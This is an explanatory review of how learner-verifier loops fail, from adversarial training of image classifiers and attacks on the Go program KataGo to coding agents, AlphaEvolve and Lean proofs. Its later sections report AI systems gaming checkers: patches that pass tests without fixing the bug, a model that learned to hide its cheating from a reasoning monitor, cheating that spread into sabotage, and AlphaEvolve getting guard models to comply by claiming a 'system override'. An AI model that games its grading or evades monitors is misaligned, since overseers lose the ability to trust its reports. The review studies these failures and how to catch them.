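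A many-step search can also fail if the classifier's gradients are missing, random or wrong. This is called gradient masking. The attacks still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and found that seven relied on masking. Its attacks reduced four of the seven to 0% accuracy and two more to below 10%, with each defence tested without any adversarial training that its designers had added. The seventh kept 55%. Mądry and colleagues' method, which did not rely on masking, kept 47%.

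Masking is hard to rule out. One warning sign is a single-step attack that works better than a many-step one, which should be impossible if the longer search is working. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs, and other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of them as safe. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case. Testing defences with standard attacks has helped more than looking for these signs. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, they found that the original papers had often overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points.

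### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking came from the design of the seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, but training can also produce it unintentionally. Single-step training is attractive because it needs much less compute than PGD, but it can fail within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a clear case of a network exploiting the weak attack it was trained against. Around epoch 13, its accuracy against that single-step attack suddenly rose, while its accuracy against a ten-step attack suddenly dropped.

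In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the failure "catastrophic overfitting" and found that small changes to the search could cause or prevent it. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each trained version with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Search used in training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
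|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| One step of 8, from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10, from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16, from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

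The two failed networks have some of the highest ordinary accuracies in the table, so a developer who looked only at that column might choose one of them. Wong and colleagues describe random-start training as effective as PGD, but their PGD run scored 4.6 points higher than the best single-step run and took more than five times as long.

Wong and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of variety in the attacks the search produced. A single step from the original picture changes each colour value by −8, 0 or +8, and the network learns to resist only those changes. When they attacked a failed network with PGD, the successful changes tended to fall between those values. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the same failure as learned gradient masking, in which the slope stops being useful for finding attacks.

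A stronger check can detect the collapse even when used sparingly. After each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on one batch of training pictures, and they stopped training when accuracy against it fell sharply. Stopping then preserved the 38.86% in the table, but it didn't make further training safe.

The random start postponed the problem to larger perturbation limits. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a larger network with AutoAttack. At a limit of 4/255, plain single-step training reached 61.58% accuracy and random-start training 54.85%. At 8/255, the plain version fell to 0% while the random-start version kept 35.77%. At 10/255, both were at 0%, while the paper's own single-step method kept 25.89%. New fast methods still have to overcome catastrophic overfitting, which is why *SORA* (2026) includes plain single-step training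 as a baseline.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can still fail when the search is strong. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on attacked test pictures. Accuracy peaked at 56.8%, shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Meanwhile, the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling.

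In this case, the classifier has become robust around the training pictures without fooling the search, but that robustness doesn't carry over to new pictures, much as a program can pass a fixed test suite and fail on other inputs. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and none clearly beat stopping early. With early stopping, the original method matched TRADES, a newer method whose reported 56.6% had looked like a substantial advance. Both methods' figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test pictures to choose when to stop.

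### Robust accuracy and its price

The best results have improved a great deal. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* reports RobustBench accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 43.21% for a model by Wong and colleagues and 70.69% for a model from 2023. The top model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which lists none newer than 2024, reaches 75.28%. Even this model misclassifies about a quarter of images under AutoAttack.

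Robustness also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The top model gets 93.6% of them right, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier trained without attacks. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only 41 and 10 models, respectively, had exact matches.

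More data and larger networks improve robustness, but perhaps not indefinitely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which CIFAR-10 robustness levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also fooled people. A classifier can't be expected to label those correctly, so 100% may be the wrong target.

### Proofs in place of attacks

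Certified training replaces the search with a proof that no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer. For small networks, a solver can determine exactly whether such a change exists. Wong and colleagues used one to check two networks that read handwritten digits. After PGD training, one network withstood a strong attack on 97.66% of pictures, and the solver proved it safe on 96.7%, so the attack missed a successful change on at most about 1% of pictures. The calculation became too large to finish when they tripled the size of the permitted change or used networks for harder datasets.

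Proof methods that need less compute find a range for each number inside the network and check whether the worst combination of values in those ranges could change the answer. Suppose a classifier is right whenever a − b + 0.1 is above zero, and a and b are both copies of one input that an attacker can set anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The result is always 0.1, so no attack exists. But a method that tracks the two ranges separately has to consider a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, which gives −0.1, so the proof fails.

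This verifier is sound but rejects some robust classifiers. Training against it favours networks whose ranges stay narrow, which restricts what they can compute and lowers their accuracy. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that certified guarantees did not match the robustness that adversarial training achieved in tests. The two figures aren't quite comparable, however, because certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy against any attack in the permitted set, while tested accuracy is an upper limit.

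### Repeated attacks on a superhuman Go program

Experiments in Go show more clearly what happens when attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing itself and is far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers could query KataGo's network but not see inside it, and they were so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat them.

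The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule against this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained another attacker against the patched version. This one exploited KataGo's misjudgement of large ring-shaped groups of stones. It won 95.7% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, although about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

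From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08%, from ring positions. By May 2023, the existing attacker won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues resumed the attacker's training, and it won again with a variation on the same idea. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked two later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Compute below is given in GPU-days, each equal to one V100 chip running for a day.

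| KataGo version | Extra training for the attacker | Attacker's wins at 4,096 positions per move | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 2,223 (from scratch) | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

KataGo's developer added positions from the December 2023 attacks to the training data before the May 2024 version, but a new attacker still won more often than the previous one. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 positions per move without using a ring.

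Tseng and colleagues also ran their own loop for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. With at least 16 positions per move, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. So the loop kept its old counterexamples, as CEGIS does, and the defenders weren't cycling, but new counterexamples kept appearing. The ninth attacker beat the final defender in 59% of games at 4,096 positions per move, using yet another kind of ring. To a person, these variations look much alike and are all easy to defend against.

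The loop could also have stopped too early, because a weak attacker can make a defender look robust. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did rather poorly against their own defenders, but the ninth attacker beat all of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the weaker attackers had got stuck in training.

Changing the network's design didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program using a transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, and a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types and cut the old attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 existing games and didn't train a new attacker, so the result is comparable to KataGo's wins over attackers it had already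 seen.

Go programs may be vulnerable partly because they practise against copies of themselves. Both Go papers suggest training against more varied opponents, but this may not work. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the fighting game *Street Fighter*, a newly trained opponent learned to beat the policies from every method tested, including methods designed for two-player competition.

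### Did attacks become more expensive?

Attacks became harder to find in some respects. Wang and colleagues' first attacker took 20 GPU-days to train, and the one that got past their patch took 2,223, though it also learned to beat KataGo when KataGo used search. They found that retraining this second attacker against the May 2023 version of KataGo took more computing per percentage point of win rate than the original attack had.

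That trend didn't continue. The extra training fell to 293 GPU-days for the May 2024 version, while the attacker's win rate rose. This may not mean that KataGo had become easier to attack, because the last attacker used a quicker training schedule than the one before it, and both built on the May 2023 attacker.

Tseng and colleagues' nine-round defender gives the best comparison, because they attacked it with a new program that had seen none of the intermediate rounds. When the defender searched 256 positions per move, the new attacker won over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training, fewer than the original attacker had needed to do this against the undefended KataGo. The defence worked much better with more search. After 1,401 GPU-days, the new attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The ninth attacker from the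 loop did win at that level, but it took 7,337 GPU-days in total.

So adversarial training made defenders that search deeply harder to beat, but did little for those that search less. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a more efficient way to generate varied attacks might make a full defence possible, since defending against any one known attack takes relatively little computing.

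### Language models

Developers train language models to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model reads). *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that stronger adaptive attacks, designed to beat a particular defence, get past defences against both. As with KataGo, a defence that stops every attack on an existing list may still fail against an attacker who can study it and try again.

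Attackers of language models also face fewer limits than attackers in the other settings. An image attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255 and a Go attacker must play legal moves, but a person attacking a chatbot can write almost anything. This makes it harder to say which attacks a search should cover or a certificate should rule out.

Adversarial training can still be useful as one part of a defence. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that, for models that take both images and text, light adversarial fine-tuning is a practical way to make extra computation at answer time improve robustness, even against strong attackers with full access to the model. The benefit depended on how closely the attacked inputs resembled the training data, so it may be smallest for the unfamiliar attacks that an adaptive attacker would look for.

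## Observation: loops in real use and how their checkers were fooled

People who use a learner-verifier loop for practical work usually can't compare the checker's verdicts with the truth the way experimenters can. They find out that the checker was fooled when someone inspects a result, notices an implausibly good score, or audits the checker. The checkers in the known cases range from small test suites, which are easy to fool, to proof checkers, which are very hard to fool.

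### Program repair tools that deleted functions

An automated repair tool edits a faulty program until the program passes its tests. Researchers call the resulting edit a plausible patch. Before 2015 they mostly counted plausible patches and seldom asked how many were correct, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020).

In 2015, Qi and colleagues examined the patches from three tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, and found that the overwhelming majority were wrong. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs, but only two of those bugs had a correct patch. Many patches gave wrong outputs even on the test inputs, but passed because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. Most of the wrong patches amounted to deleting a feature of the program. This removed the crash along with the feature, and the tests didn't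 check that the feature still worked. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could only delete features, and it found at least as many correct patches as each of the other three. Also in 2015, Smith and colleagues ran patches on a second set of tests that the tools had not used, and many patches failed some of them.

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2016) reports that the damage included new security holes and the loss of core functions. It attributes this partly to the learner, since some tools could make very few correct edits.

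Researchers responded by generating extra tests and by training models to predict which patches are correct. The problem is now smaller but remains. *CodeMechanic* (2026) presents a tool that repairs security faults and checks each patch by replaying an input that used to trigger the fault. The researchers inspected its 51 plausible patches by hand. A third did the same as the developers' fix, a third blocked the reported fault but not related problems that the developers had also fixed, and a third broke something the program was meant to do.

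### Coding agents and their tests

Coding agents run the same kind of loop with a much stronger learner. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for these agents, gives an agent a problem report from an open-source Python project. The agent's patch passes if certain tests that failed before now succeed and certain others still succeed. The agent doesn't see these tests, but developers use tests of the same form as rewards in training. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened in 2024.

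Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the benchmark ran only the test files that the human developers had changed along with their fix. When they ran all of each project's tests on patches from three agents, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They also had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the human fix, and 29.6% of accepted patches behaved differently. In one case, a geometry library wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates when it ran in a certain mode. The agent's patch turned off the error in that mode, so points that did have imaginary coordinates got through. The researchers estimate that about 11% of accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points.

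The number of tasks that look exploitable depends on the attacker. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude models for patches that pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran each patch alongside the human fix. One patch applied encryption settings only to the exact file names that appeared in the test.

| What Rajan examined | Exploitable or wrong |
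|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, attacked by Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% of 49 tasks |
| The same tasks, attacked by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark, attacked by Sonnet 5.5 | 23% of 100 tasks |
| DeepSWE 1.1, another newer benchmark, attacked by Sonnet 5.5 | 8% of 112 tasks |
| Passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE 1.1 | 0.9% of 1,344 patches |
| Passing patches used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B | 6.9% of 873 patches |
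| Passing patches in NVIDIA's training set Open-SWE-Traces | 2.3% of 384 patches |

The first two rows count any difference in behaviour from the human fix, which need not be an error. The attackers saw part of that fix, and without it Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on only 32% of tasks. The last three rows matter more for training because they concern models that were trying to solve the task. SWE-agent-LM-32B's developers kept each of its training examples because the patch passed the tests. One of the wrong patches recognised the tests' random seeds and looked up the answers in a table, and another removed security checks from a login system. Other models, not people, judged which patches were wrong. Their reviews put the share of wrong patches in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data between 6.4% and 10.5%.

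Repairing the tests proved harder than finding the gaps. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the known exploits, but of the tests that ran properly, 61.9% also rejected the human fix. Each of these would have added a spurious counterexample to the checker. A judge model classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan now keeps a new test only if the human fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. This method has produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches that a wider search found in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data.

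False rejections are common too. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks, about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it hadn't asked for.

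A model can pass such a test if it has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software, in which the required option first appeared. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. According to Rajan, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Its maintainers then spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks, and Rajan found the 23% in the table after those repairs.

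### Cheating in developers' own training runs

Developers have also caught models cheating during training. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned to end a program before its tests could run. They caught it by having a second model read the first one's written reasoning, where it often stated its plan. They then closed the loopholes. In a further experiment, they penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, and the model learned to cheat without writing about it. A developer who relied on the reasoning alone would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

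MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported later in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging research code. They had first told the model about possible cheats, so the result doesn't show how often a model would find them unaided. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those environments didn't stop it from cheating, but largely prevented the misbehaviour elsewhere.

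### Evolutionary search with automatic scoring

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite programs and a scoring program to decide which versions to build on. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 math problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

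The mathematicians also describe a "cheating phenomenon". On the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function, and the scorer estimated its integrals numerically. The search always ended with a wildly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because the estimates were inaccurate. The team didn't go back to this problem, but on several related ones they allowed only functions made of flat steps of equal width, which a program can integrate exactly, and AlphaEvolve improved on the earlier results.

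The team designed a later scorer to be safe from the start. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can slide around a corner in a corridor. If a scorer checks the shape's position only at certain moments, the shape can pass through a wall between checks. This scorer therefore counted only the parts of the shape that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. For a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a proven volume of at least 1.81, which the team believes is larger than the two earlier candidates.

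Scorers that relied on language models were harder to repair. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve could question a cheap model that was given a hidden function and told not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found questions that made the model reveal the formula. Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the model's answers to "yes" and "no", which stopped the leak, but the model often answered wrongly and the resulting programs were less reliable than the team had hoped.

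In a logic puzzle, cheap models played three guards who tell the truth or lie according to fixed rules. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have won the top prize of $110 every time, but they earned only $83 on average because the models playing the guards misunderstood them. AlphaEvolve then tried simpler wording, followed by manipulation, and finally won $110 every time by telling the guards that a "system override" required them to be truthful. The honest solution lost to an exploit because the checker sometimes wrongly rejected it, as in the theory of fixed verifiers.

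*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports similar trouble with AlphaEvolve, which was used to look for a measure of progress in a procedure that simplifies singular points of geometric shapes. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve cheated by using data that revealed how far the procedure had run, such as a count of objects created so far.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolved programs for graphics chips, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers ran the code and found that one of the supposedly fastest programs was slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that the search had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. The company tightened the evaluation and said it would revise its claims.

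A fast, imperfect scorer is much less dangerous if an exact check follows. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used ordinary rounded arithmetic during the search. A separate program then recalculated the result with exact fractions and rounded every logarithm in the direction that could only weaken the claim. The search could still have wasted time exploiting rounding errors, but a false result produced that way couldn't have passed the final check.

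### Proof checkers

The proof checker Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. People who accept the formal statement of a theorem therefore don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Some of AI's largest successes in mathematics have used Lean. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. In the same month, according to Andreas Maier in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which improved on the AlphaEvolve bound, and formalised the exponent in Lean. A year earlier, Georgiev and colleagues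 had shown a fully automatic chain in which AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second system proved a formula for its size, and a third turned the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proofs were too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems with many duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate that the statement was unprovable or empty. Many of the other warnings concern Lean's conventions, such as defining 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, which can silently change a problem's meaning.

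One faulty statement concerned an endless repeating word whose shortest period is N. The translator wrote that no number smaller than N is a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, which meant anything could be proved from them. The audit includes a model's proof that exploits this contradiction, and the kernel was right to accept the proof. The statement has since been corrected in the benchmark.

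The same thing happened with an open research problem. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of questions, but in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal statement until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Such a mistake is more likely to be caught in a famous conjecture, because many experts will read its formal statement, but nobody reads thousands of training problems so closely. The risk also applies when a model writes the statements during training. Gupta and Joshi report that the majority-vote method JURY-RL, which relies on such statements, has a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it approves are wrong.

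Faulty statements can lower provers' scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Correcting statements that had been too weak lowered the scores.

Software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a search command called "apply?" could leave a gap in a proof, and a second error could then stop Lean, without a warning, before it passed the theorem to the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug, so the kernel never checked those theorems. Lean's developers fixed the bug, and the Lean community later released a stricter checker called comparator, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that it doesn't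 cover every failure of this kind. In Rajan's audit, an attacking model got a Lean proof accepted by switching off the kernel's type check, and Rajan wrote a fix for that task.

### How common is the cheating?

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training from human feedback, warned in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Forbes Australia*, he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Srivastava and Aggarwal are much more optimistic about automatic checks. In a survey discussed by Gupta and Joshi, Srivastava and Aggarwal present RLVR as effectively free of reward hacking because, they argue, a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

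The Lean cases show that this is too strong. A model that can't trick the kernel may still get credit for a theorem that the kernel never checked, or for one that means something other than what was intended. The cases also support Christiano's claim that models game their grading, but they provide little evidence about whether this will lead to a takeover.

They also do not show how often models cheat. Rajan found 0.9% of passing patches on DeepSWE to be wrong, while another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing runs on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and used different rules. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it broke a stated requirement when run and three model reviews agreed, so 0.9% is a minimum.

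Published cases can't settle the question, because people report only the exploits they notice, and an impossible score is easier to notice than a small unearned gain. They also rarely run the same loop with a better checker, so we usually don't know how much harm an exploit did. Rajan doesn't say how the faulty tests affected training, but cites another team that reports gains from training with stronger tests.

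Some checkers have resisted attack so far. Rajan gave an attacking agent an hour on each of 61 scientific tasks, with instructions to fool the grader, and the agent passed none. But this was one attempt per task by one model, and on SWE-bench Verified a newer model found exploits in more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.
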